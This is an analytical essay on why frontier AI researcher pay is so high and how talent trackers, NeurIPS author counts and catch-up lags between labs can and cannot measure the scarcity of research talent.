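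Suppose researcher A is 1 percent better than researcher B. That advantage is worth $100 million a year to a lab with $10 billion of compute, but only $1 million to a lab with $100 million. If there is one lab of each size, A's premium could be as low as $1 million, because the smaller lab stops bidding at that point. But if the smaller lab raises its compute budget to $8 billion, the premium has to be at least $80 million, even though A is no better at the job and the number of researchers hasn't changed. Something like this probably happened in 2025, when Meta began bidding for people who already worked at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

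Real budgets also differ widely, though less than the hypothetical ones. By Epoch AI's figures, a 1 percent gain on research compute would have been worth $41 million to Anthropic in 2025 and $1.4 million to MiniMax over nine months.

Gabaix and Landier estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016 percent, yet in their model the best one earned over 500 percent more. They also attributed the sixfold rise in American chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003 to a sixfold rise in the value of large companies. In their model, pay can rise this way even if no one becomes more talented and the number of good managers doesn't fall.

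The model fits AI labs imperfectly. A chief executive runs a whole company, while research leads share their decisions with a team, and nobody can measure in advance whether one lead will be 1 percent better than another. The gain from a better lead is also worth less if a rival soon copies the method. The model explains how pay could be very high even if differences in ability are small, but it doesn't show that the differences between research leads are small.

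Reading pay as evidence of scarcity also assumes that employers know who is good. Marko Terviö's *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2009) examines a market in which people can prove their talent only on the job and can then leave for the highest bidder. No employer wants to pay for the trial, since a competitor may get the benefit, so employers try out too few newcomers and pay too much for people with a record. This seems to describe large training runs well, since one full experiment can cost 100 million yuan or more, according to 华尔街见闻. A lab may pay $20 million for someone who has already led such a run even if hundreds of untried people could lead one.

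### Rivals, recipes, shares and bottlenecks

Employers may also pay to keep a researcher away from a rival. Ning argues that they base their bids on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the person. Suppose a researcher would add $20 million to a lab's value, but the lab would lose $60 million in business if its closest competitor hired them instead. The lab could sensibly pay up to $80 million, four times what the researcher would add.

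The Chinese company that tried to get a competitor's ten most important people to leave was bidding partly to weaken that competitor. Losing them would hurt the competitor even if they founded start-ups instead of working for the Chinese company.

Another motive is to learn how a rival trains its models. Chinese researchers call this knowledge a "recipe". It covers the size of the model, the mix of data, the training route and the small tricks that make it work. In 2024 ByteDance paid tens of millions of yuan to hire Zhou Chang, who had led multimodal pretraining at Alibaba, and it made rapid progress in the same area. An employee of another large model company told 36Kr that the company was copying ByteDance's data operation by hiring for each post in turn, and that anyone who came over could double their pay. Some candidates reveal their team's methods for free during interviews.

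Rising share prices have also increased pay. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. A $1 million stock grant from March 2025 could therefore have been worth almost $16 million fourteen months later, even if the employee was easy to replace throughout. The gain would be somewhat less after allowing for the new shares Anthropic sold to investors.

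Ning's own explanation is a "bottleneck premium". Ning argues that ability gets someone into the market, but the extra money goes to people working on whatever is currently limiting progress. When the bottleneck moves, so does the premium, even if the person's skills are as good as ever. Meta's recruits in 2025 included Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, at a time when rival labs were trying to build such models. That fits Ning's account, though Meta would presumably have wanted two accomplished researchers anyway.

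These explanations make different predictions, at least if each operates alone.

| Explanation | Junior pay | Pay after a move | Pay if compute budgets fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people have the skill | Rises little | Stays high wherever a lab needs the skill | Falls, but leads keep a large premium |
| Compute budgets are large | Rises at labs with large budgets | Rises most at a lab with a larger budget | Falls roughly in proportion |
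| Labs want to deny rivals staff | Rises little | Jumps for a close rival's key people | Holds up while the rivalry lasts |
| Labs want rivals' methods | Rises little for newcomers | Jumps, then fades as the methods age | Holds up if copying still saves money |
| Share prices have risen | Rises for everyone with shares | Depends on the shares lost and gained | Follows the share price |
| The work has a bottleneck | Rises in the favoured specialty | Follows the specialty | Falls, or shifts to another specialty |

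Junior pay is the easiest of the three to check. Two years before 华尔街见闻 published its figures, doctoral interns in China earned an average of 10,000 yuan a month. Those in core areas can now earn that in two days. Labs can't be paying the increase to buy rivals' methods or deny them staff, because a student who has never worked at a lab has no methods to sell, and no competitor loses much when the student goes elsewhere. Large budgets can explain the increase, as can rising share prices where interns expect to become employees.

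Someone who thinks skill is scarce could reply that companies pay the best students so much because a few of them will become very valuable research leads. That's plausible for the several dozen top graduates at each company, but it explains less about ordinary researchers, whose minimum acceptable pay rose in a year from over 1 million yuan to over 2 million.

Large raises for researchers who change jobs are weaker evidence of scarcity than they look, because pay was rising fast for everyone. At a dinner that 华尔街见闻 describes, researchers guessed that a colleague who had changed jobs had got a 50 percent raise. The colleague's pay had actually tripled, from 1 million yuan to 3 million, but a year later nobody found 3 million surprising. Compared with the new minimum of about 2 million, the premium was close to the 50 percent they had guessed. ByteDance also had to pay more to people who stayed.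 At the end of 2025 it raised its bonus budget by 35 percent, put more money into pay rises and lifted the salary ceiling at every grade.

The doubled pay for ByteDance's data staff is better evidence that companies pay for knowledge of methods, because the hiring company was choosing people for their role in a particular operation. Showing whether such pay falls as the methods age would require data on the same people's second and third job changes, which headhunters' anecdotes can't provide.

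Compute budgets haven't fallen, and nearly every large pay offer on record was made during a boom, so the last prediction remains untested. Ning reports that the four largest cloud companies plan to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) put the first-half cost at 55 percent of revenue.

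Ning expects pay to adjust faster if the big companies start to invest less while their free cash flow stays negative and lenders become more cautious. Amazon's investment is about to exceed its yearly cash flow from operations. Tencent's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time in years, though Tencent attributes this to advance payments for compute. If top pay then fell by half while the same people kept doing the same work, much of the current premium must have come from the companies' budgets.

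For now, the best substitute is to compare pay over time. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* repeats a New York Times estimate that DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each when Google bought the company in 2014. By 2017 top AI pay had reached $500,000, and around 2023 packages for leading software engineers passed $700,000. Anthropic's average is now about $1.3 million. Far more people know how to train large models than in 2014, which by itself should have lowered pay, so demand must have grown faster than supply. The most obvious reason is the size of compute budgets.

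Large budgets best explain the general level of pay, since they account for high pay for interns as well as leads. Rivalry and the purchase of methods probably explain some of the biggest offers. Scarcity of skill may also raise pay at the top, but none of the pay data isolates its effect.

### Common mistakes with pay figures

The most common mistake is to treat an offer's value as money received. Meta's largest ordinary packages, at $300 million over four years, come to $75 million a year. Kabir reports that a researcher left Meta in September 2026, a year after being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. If such a package paid out equally over four years, someone who left after one year would have kept about a quarter of it. Some contracts also make people who leave early repay part of their signing bonus. An employer can also make its first-year pay look more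 generous, without increasing the total, by letting shares vest (become the employee's property) sooner.

Anthropic's $1.3 million is also an average across everyone on the payroll, from research leads to recruiters and salespeople, so it doesn't show how much the leads earn. If 100 leads earned $20 million each, their pay would total $2 billion a year, almost a third of the staff bill, and the other 5,200 people would average about $920,000. The company average could be exactly the same if nobody earned more than $3 million.

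Founders' wealth should be left out of both calculations. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Anthropic pays its founders under a policy of internal parity. Each has about $29 billion, whatever their role. They have that much because they started a company that became very valuable, so the sum is not the market price of a researcher.

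The date on which stock is valued can matter more than the number of shares. Accountants normally value an employee's stock when it is granted and spread that cost over the vesting period. If the share price then rises, the company's accounts can show far less than its employees now own, while a newspaper that uses the latest price can make an old grant look like a very large recent offer. Employees may value the shares differently from both. When Anthropic let employees sell some of theirs in spring 2026, many preferred to keep them.

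Shares in a private company may also end up worthless. In several recent deals, a large company has hired a start-up's founders and licensed its technology without buying the start-up. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for a licence and hired nearly all of Inflection's staff. Investors have first claim on such payments. Ning cites an analysis by the venture firm Founder Collective in which Inflection's early investors got back 1.1 to 1.5 times their money, while ordinary employees' options paid almost nothing.

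The price of one of these deals is therefore a poor guide to anyone's pay. Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence from Character.AI and rehired its two founders. In October 2026 what remained of Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, and Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for some of its remaining technology licences. The difference suggests that Google mainly wanted the people, but the technology had also had two years to go out of date.

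Pay figures leave out some of what attracts researchers. One doctoral student in Shanghai turned down an AI start-up because its rival could arrange a university teaching post. Tencent has given researchers from Silicon Valley teams to lead. A co-founder of Anthropic publicly refused to match Meta's pay, which a lab can do if people want to work there. So two labs might find the same person equally hard to replace and still pay very different amounts.

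### Working back from an offer

Despite these problems, an offer can be informative if the budget behind it is known. Suppose a lab pays someone $75 million a year more than the next-best candidate would accept, and this person will direct $10 billion of compute. The offer makes commercial sense if the lab expects them to use the compute 0.75 percent better than the other candidate. If they will direct only $1 billion, the lab must expect a difference of 7.5 percent. The same offer would therefore be much stronger evidence of rare skill if it came from a lab with a small budget, unless the lab was mainly trying to hurt a competitor or learn its methods.

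The calculation doesn't show how many people could do the work. A 0.75 percent gap could separate the best of 50 people from the second best, or someone with a proven record from 5,000 people the lab has never tested. The calculation also doesn't show how long it would take to replace someone, since a lab might pay the same amount to avoid a month of total standstill or several years of slightly slower progress.

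Low pay wouldn't settle whether talent is scarce either. If ten labs each need one research lead and 20 equally good people can do the job, none of the 20 can charge much extra, because someone else will do the work for less. But if all 20 refused together, all ten labs would have to stop until they had trained replacements. An individual's pay depends on how much worse the next available person is, so it can be low even when a joint refusal would leave the labs with no one to hire.

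## Reading trackers of where researchers move

When a lab loses a researcher, it can hire a replacement from a rival or someone who has never worked at a frontier lab. Talent-flow trackers, datasets that record researchers' moves between employers or countries, sometimes show which happened, while pay offers rarely do. Trackers also supply many of the press figures on which lab is winning the competition for staff.

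### How trackers follow people

Most company trackers use public career profiles, mainly from LinkedIn. Software finds people with job titles such as "research scientist" and records a move when someone lists a new employer. The method covers millions of people cheaply, but it misses anyone without a profile, which may include research leads tired of hearing from recruiters. It can also date moves wrongly, because people often update their profiles late. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described reports that Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to 12 months, during which they drew a salary without working. A tracker would probably count them as DeepMind staff until the clause ran out. Mira Murati also hired 20 people from OpenAI before announcing Thinking Machines Lab, so they probably couldn't have listed it as their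 employer yet.

Job titles are another problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic use "member of technical staff" very widely, both for people who choose the methods for a training run and for people who maintain internal software. A tracker that includes the title counts many people who aren't research leads, while one that excludes it misses much of each lab's staff.

Conference author lists don't depend on LinkedIn, which makes them more useful for tracking researchers in China, but they include only people who publish. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind has introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive generative-AI papers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that researchers publish less after they move to industry. Someone may therefore drop off the author lists just as they start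 learning to lead large runs. Akcigit and colleagues avoided the problem of outdated profiles by matching publications to US Census data on employers and employees, for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, but their sample still includes only people who have published.

Press reports name researchers who move, but they mostly cover the famous ones, and the totals depend on who compiles them. Keenable, a service that compiles such lists by machine, has produced three for much the same period, from January 2025 to August 2026. *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* lists 68 moves between labs, 47 of them to or from Meta. *Meta pulled 19 of 46 tracked frontier-lab researchers* lists 46 moves and notes that it is "not a census of hiring". *The talent war runs one way* lists only 14, and from these it describes a flow out of the big labs and into OpenAI and Anthropic.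 Such lists can confirm that a particular person moved, but their totals are close to useless.

### Hires and departures at the labs

Zeki, a British data company, has the most recent figures for individual labs. In August 2026 it compiled public information on 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff, but left out managers and executives. Its data therefore probably omits some research leads, such as Anthropic's head of training.

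Nolan, citing Zeki's analysis, reports that DeepMind hired about 12 people in these roles for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Research and engineering staff have grown by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI, 152 percent at Anthropic and 27 percent at DeepMind. Over four years, those rates would multiply staff by 15 at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 2.6 at DeepMind.

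The ratio of hires to departures looks like a measure of whether people want to stay, but it depends just as much on how fast the lab is growing. Suppose a lab's staff grows by a fraction $g$ in a year, while people equal to a fraction $a$ of the starting staff leave. The lab has to hire enough people to cover both, so its ratio is

$$r = \frac{g + a}{a} = 1 + \frac{g}{a}$$

If Anthropic and DeepMind each lost 10 percent of their researchers in a year while growing at the rates Zeki gives, Anthropic's ratio would be about 16 and DeepMind's 3.7. Differences in growth could therefore explain more than half of the gap between 22 and 2, even if people at both labs were equally likely to leave. DeepMind's fall from 12 to 2 could likewise reflect a sixfold rise in departures, a five-sixths drop in hiring, or changes in both.

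DeepMind almost certainly gained specialists in large language models and multimodal systems over the past year, although Nolan describes Zeki's finding as a "net loss" in these areas. Nolan calls it a loss because 19.2 percent of the people who left specialised in them, against 15.6 percent of those who joined. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 leavers it lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31. Their share of the staff may still have fallen.

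The earlier data come from SignalFire (2025), a venture-capital firm that tracks more than 650 million people. It found that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. The Meta figure covers the whole company, because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire didn't publish the counts behind these ratios, so 8 to 1 could mean 80 people against ten or eight against one. As SignalFire acknowledged, DeepMind also had a larger team for rivals to recruit from.

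A third tracker, People in AI, uses LinkedIn profiles and keyword searches. Ning reports its August 2026 finding that Meta had hired 778 research scientists over the previous twelve months and lost 785. Meta therefore had a net loss of seven research scientists in a year when it was making some of the largest pay offers on record.

The 785 departures probably include layoffs as well as researchers hired away by rivals. Meta laid off more than 600 people from its AI division in October 2025 (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025, *AI Spillover is Different*), and some of them were probably research scientists. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* likewise found that some of the more than 50 researchers and engineers who left xAI after SpaceX bought it had been fired or laid off. A company doesn't usually lay off people it thinks it can't replace, so a tracker that mixes layoffs with resignations can make talent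 look scarcer than the employer believes it is.

An attrition rate can depend heavily on whether departures are divided by the starting or the final headcount, as figures for Anthropic from People in AI show. Anthropic's research pool grew by about 150 percent in a year, and nearly three-quarters of the people in it at the end had joined during that year. If the pool started with 100 people, it ended with 250. With no departures, 150 of the 250, or 60 percent, would be new. For nearly three-quarters to be new, about 33 of the original 100 must have left the pool, though some may only have changed job titles. Those departures are about 33 percent of the starting pool but only 13 percent of the final one, and a tracker could reasonably publish either figure as the attrition rate.

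The three trackers give very different numbers of hires per departure. SignalFire's figures come from its *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), as reported in OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*.

| Tracker | People counted | Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignalFire | Engineers | Year to August 2025 | 2.68 | 2.18 | 2.07 | 1.17 |
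| Zeki | Researchers and advanced engineers | 2025; third quarter of 2026 for Google | 22 | 5.7 | 3 | About 2 (DeepMind only) |
| People in AI | Research staff | Year to August 2026 | About 5.5 (implied) | – | 0.99 | – |

Different periods and job definitions explain some of this, but probably not all. If Anthropic's engineering staff grew by 152 percent a year, the rate Zeki gives for its research staff, a ratio of 2.68 hires per departure would mean that the number of engineers leaving in a single year equaled 90 percent of the starting staff. SignalFire's own retention figure rules that out. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also warned that the newer labs' small staffs and short histories make retention hard to judge.

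SignalFire and Zeki at least agree on the order, with Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. Ning thinks People in AI's data should be used only to tell which of two companies ranks higher, not by how much, and that is sensible advice for all three trackers.

### More concentrated hiring, but changing leaders

None of these trackers provides much information about the years before the current boom. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to track AI workers' moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. They classified a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, then counted moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

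AI hiring became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, as the share going to the top tenth of companies rose from 55.8 to 73 percent. Companies that had already hired many AI workers also attracted more than their share of new ones. In the United States, the study estimates that a company with ten times as many past AI hires as another could expect about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about nine times for other workers. But non-AI hiring was more concentrated throughout, with the top tenth taking about 83 percent, so AI hiring was partly catching up with the rest of the economy.

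The leading companies in AI changed more often than those in other fields. Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, a measure that gives a company a high score if it hires from other companies with high scores. In an average year, 72.6 percent of the American companies in the top tenth for AI stayed there, compared with 90.5 percent for other work. Companies outside the top tenth were about three times as likely to enter it in AI as in other work.

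If a few companies had know-how that nobody else could obtain, we might expect the same companies to stay at the centre. The turnover suggests that outsiders could acquire the know-how by hiring, at least before 2023. But the ten most central American companies in 2022 included Walmart, General Motors and JPMorgan Chase, so the study covers a much broader range of AI work than frontier training. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was a listed company.

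The study also can't show how many people were entering the field. Li and colleagues counted a move as an AI move only if the person was leaving an AI-related job. A physicist who left a bank's trading desk to train language models would therefore count as a non-AI worker, and a student's first job wouldn't count as a move at all.

### Circulation and new supply

Moves between labs show that employers want the same people, but they don't show how many such people exist. If a fifth of research leads changed employer every year, a tracker would report 20 percent turnover whether there were 300 leads or 30,000. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes labs as "hiring from the same small pool of researchers". The moves it reports are good evidence that the pool is shared, but not that it is small.

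A better approach is to treat the labs as one group and separate three quantities. Gross hiring is the total number of people the labs hire. New entrants are the hires who come from outside the group. Net growth is new entrants minus the people who leave the group. A move from one lab to another adds to gross hiring but doesn't change net growth, because the researcher stays in the group.

Suppose five labs employ 10,000 researchers between them at the start of a year. The table compares an ordinary year with one in which the labs bid hard for each other's staff.

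| | Ordinary year | Bidding war |
|---|---|---|
| Hires from another of the five labs | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| New entrants | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Gross hiring | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Departures to another of the five labs | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| Departures from the group | 800 | 800 |
| All departures | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Net growth | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hires per departure | 1.5 | 1.25 |

In the bidding war, gross hiring rises by two-thirds and departures double. Newspapers could report 2,000 more moves than in the ordinary year, but the labs would end either year with the same number of researchers.

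New entrants are the best sign of supply elasticity, or how much the number of available workers grows when pay rises. If the bidding war raised pay and the labs still found only 1,800 outsiders, supply was inelastic that year. Supply would look much more elastic if the same pay rise had brought in 5,000. One year may be too short to judge, though, because people need time to retrain.

The published trackers give only some of these quantities. People in AI reports Meta's gross hiring (778) and net growth (minus seven), but Ning doesn't report how many of the 778 came from outside the frontier labs. In Zeki's data, Anthropic hired 25 percent of the people who left DeepMind over the past year, Meta hired 21 percent and OpenAI hired 14 percent, so at least 60 percent of these departures were circulation.

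Combined growth is more informative, because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have all grown quickly since 2022 and can't all have done so by hiring from each other. Nolan also gives a rate of 23 percent a year for the whole sector. Nolan applies this rate to hiring, but if it describes headcount at Zeki's ten companies, their research and engineering staff rose from about 17,000 to 20,900 in the latest year. The extra 3,900 people would have to have come from outside the ten companies or from other jobs within them, and still more must have joined to replace those who left.

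Many entrants seem to be experienced people from neighbouring fields. According to People in AI, Anthropic's researchers had been in their current jobs for a median of 0.8 years but had 12 to 16 years of professional experience on average. Labs have been training large language models for well under 12 years, so a typical researcher there must have spent much of their career on something else. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, though some may work on devices rather than models.

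Labs also hire from universities. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a July 2026 article by Zhang Yaqi, lists four professors who had joined Meta, Anthropic or DeepMind that year. Zhang attributes the trend mainly to compute that universities can't afford. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who went to labs on academic leave to stay there. These moves add to the labs' supply of researchers now but leave fewer people to teach the next group of students.

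Companies are also hiring fewer beginners. SignalFire (2026) found that 12 large technology companies were hiring about 65 percent fewer new graduates than in 2019. Anthropic and other labs recruit heavily from some of these companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, so the labs may have fewer experienced outsiders to hire in a few years. The Council of Economic Advisers concluded in January 2025 that demand for AI talent appeared to be growing faster than the supply trained at American colleges, but cautioned that it could assess demand only to a limited extent.

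Tracker data cover researchers and engineers in general. A lab could double its technical staff without gaining anyone who can lead a pretraining run. It could also gain several leads by promoting its own staff, which a tracker that looks for changes of employer would not record. For example, the tracker would not show that someone who joined as a junior researcher in 2023 took charge of RL training in 2026. If most leads learn the job this way, trackers miss the main source of new supply.

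Moves between labs can also add to the supply of talent. When a lead leaves, a deputy may take over and learn the job, while the lead teaches new colleagues elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found some support for this kind of learning in a study of more than 16,000 American firms. Companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from firms that had invested in AI. The gains were considerable when those firms had few layers of management and experimented often, but small otherwise. A move between two labs therefore may or may not increase the total number of capable leads.

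### Do conference authors tell us about research leads?

The best-known tracker of which countries AI researchers work in is based on authors at NeurIPS, the AI conference. The think tank MacroPolo ran it until closing in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment published a new edition in September 2026. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and Carnegie used AI tools to trace the careers of more than 10,000 of them. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the share of tracked researchers working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the share in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent.

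The share of authors working in China could have risen without any researchers moving there from the United States. Carnegie defines origin by where people took their first degree. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of authors who began in China rose from 46 to 57 percent, and the share of those authors who work there rose from 57 to 69 percent. Authors who both began and work in China therefore rose from 26 to 39 percent of all authors, and they make up nearly all of those working in China in both years. About half of this rise comes from a larger share of authors having started in China, and the rest from a larger share of them working there. New researchers who had never left the country could account for both changes.

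The number of authors in the United States has probably grown too. A 34.2 percent share of 25,677 authors is about 8,800 people, which would be a fall since 2022 only if the conference had at least about 18,900 authors that year. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that submissions grew by 38 percent in the latest year alone. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, there were still only about 18,600 in 2024, two years later.

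Carnegie also gives a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match the difference between the number of sampled authors who studied in each country and the number who work there, so they almost certainly count moves made over whole careers, not just those made in 2025.

A separate count suggests that the percentages are less exact than they look. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 random papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that half had started out in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, while Carnegie's figure was 57 percent. Random sampling alone can't explain a gap that large. The two teams may have treated missing information differently. Affiliations are also hard to classify because many leading authors hold posts at both a university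 and an AI lab, according to AI World's analysis of the same conference.

Carnegie gives three reasons for using NeurIPS: using the same conference allows like-for-like comparisons over time, its authors are the "elite talent most likely to take the technology to new frontiers", and the new edition extends the only continuous study of such people over the past six years. The first and third are good reasons to keep using the same measure, although the conference has grown a great deal and Carnegie has changed how it samples. But they don't show that the measure identifies people who could lead a frontier training run, which Carnegie assumes in its second reason.

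Carnegie also calls the authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, which overstates how selective this group of 25,677 is. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of the papers submitted, and each paper has several authors. The middle estimate of research leads worldwide was 360. Even if all of them had a paper at the 2025 conference, they would be only 1.4 percent of the authors. China's share rose by the equivalent of about 3,500 people, nearly ten times that estimate, so the rise could have happened without any change in where the leads work.

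Publishing and leading also require different experience, since most academic authors can't afford large training runs. Some leads publish nothing for years because their employers don't let them. Google had the most top authors of any institution in 2022, and Peking University had the most in 2025. Google may have lost researchers in between, but it also tightened its publication rules. The 356 people named on DeepSeek's main papers are a closer sample of people who build near-frontier models, though most of them weren't leads either.

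NeurIPS authorship is better evidence of how many people could learn to do frontier research. An accepted paper usually means that its main authors can design an experiment and get it to run, and labs recruit from this group. The talent and compute theses differ on how many of these authors could lead a large training run after a few years with a big enough cluster.

Finding out would require following the same people over time, but each edition of the tracker draws a new sample. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has already followed up on 675 authors from the 2019 conference to see whether Chinese researchers in the United States had returned home. Someone could use the same list to check how many have since led a large training run, and how long they had worked at a lab with enough compute before they did.

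## Timing how fast newcomers and rivals reproduce frontier results

A finished model is better evidence of skill than a record of who moved where. If a lab matches a rival's best result, somebody there was able to choose the methods and make them work. The catch-up lag is the time between a result at one lab and the first comparable result at another. A short lag suggests that more than one lab has the skill. But lags are easy to get wrong because they vary with the test used. In July 2026 a single Chinese model was ahead of the American frontier on one test, about a month behind on a popular index and more than seven months behind on hard maths.

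The time a new company takes to get from founding to near-frontier work is a different measure from the time an established rival takes to copy a result. The rival already has a cluster, data and people who have trained large models. A new company has to assemble all three, so its history can show how long it takes to develop research leads, unless it hired people who already had that experience.

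### How to measure a lag

The result has to be specific enough for two people to agree on whether another lab has matched it. A score of 70 percent on a particular test is specific enough, but "a reasoning model" is too vague. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to 17 tests, setting a threshold at every five percentage points on most of them. It measures the time between a closed model (one whose parameters the developer keeps private) first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model crossing it.

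Release dates need correcting, because labs often keep a finished model private for a while. Call the gap between the two release dates $P$, the time the leader kept its model private $s_L$, and the time the follower kept its own private $s_F$. Then

$$\text{gap between finished models} = P + s_L - s_F$$

$$\text{copying time after the leader's release} = P - s_F$$

The gap between finished models shows how far apart the labs were. The copying time is the better measure of the follower's skill if the follower learned what to do from the leader's release, but the follower may have started earlier because of a rumour or a good guess.

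A leading lab can have a model for months before the public gets one as good. According to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the public got Fable 5 on 9 June. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at about 161 and Fable 5 at 160. Anthropic therefore seems to have had a model of this standard 105 days before the public did. Ergo, whose weights Amazon released on 1 December, was 175 days behind Fable 5 on a different index. Counting from February would make the gap 280 days, if the February version of Mythos Preview was as good as the later one.

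Developers also tune their models for well-known tests, which can make the models look closer to the frontier than they are. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government testing body, evaluated the model on tests it had fixed in advance, some of them not public, and found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The model scored 74 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, against 81 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, it scored 44 percent against 78.

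The LessWrong analysis found the same pattern, with open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Private tests can exaggerate the lag, though, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose software sometimes makes the models perform slightly worse.

There's no standard way to correct a lag for compute, so it is safer to report the compute ratio next to it. Reproducing a result in six months is harder with a tenth of the leader's compute than with the same amount. Part of any lag is the time a training run takes. Epoch AI points out that if a run lasts three months, a rival that learned every detail of the method on release day would still finish three months late.

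### o1 and AlphaFold 2

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models are trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train and o1 about $4 \times 10^{25}$, so DeepSeek may have needed only a tenth as much compute. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added relatively little compute. Neither figure includes the experiments before the final run.

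The 4.3-month lag also depends on which versions of o1 and R1 one compares. Epoch AI dates the full version of o1 to 17 December 2024, 34 days before the original R1. On Epoch AI's index, full o1 scored 142.7, and the updated R1 of 28 May 2025 scored 142.2. If the updated R1 counts as the first real match for full o1, the lag is 5.3 months.

Other labs also released reasoning models within months. Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, 165 days after OpenAI announced o1. But Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. This is hearsay, and "reproduced" could mean a small experiment that was nowhere near a product. If the rumour is true, more than 90 percent of the public lag was spent on something other than working out the method.

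A small academic team needed very little information to build a rival to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team built its system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's appearance. It knew the broad design of AlphaFold 2 but not the exact architecture or training methods, because DeepMind's paper came out on the same day as the team's own, 15 July 2021. On proteins from a 2020 contest, RoseTTAFold's average TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, was 80.3 percent, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

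So it took seven months to get within ten points, and a full match would have taken longer. The academics came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had worked on protein structure for more than twenty years. The case shows that experts can rebuild most of a breakthrough from a rough description, but we can't tell from it how quickly anyone else could have done so.

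### From founding to near the frontier

Three companies founded in 2023 have come close to the frontier. The table lists an early near-frontier model from each and the American model it roughly matched. The comparisons for xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Moonshot AI (the Chinese start-up that makes the Kimi models) come from Epoch AI's index.

| Company | Founded | Model | Time from founding | Comparable earlier model |
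|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 18 months | o1-preview, 4.3 months earlier |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 28 months | OpenAI's o3, 2.8 months earlier |
| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 32 months | OpenAI's o3, 6.7 months earlier |

DeepSeek reproduced frontier results fastest, mostly with researchers who had never worked for an American lab. But it had a head start because it grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had already bought about 10,000 GPUs and employed people who knew how to run them. A fairer starting date might be a year or two before its founding.

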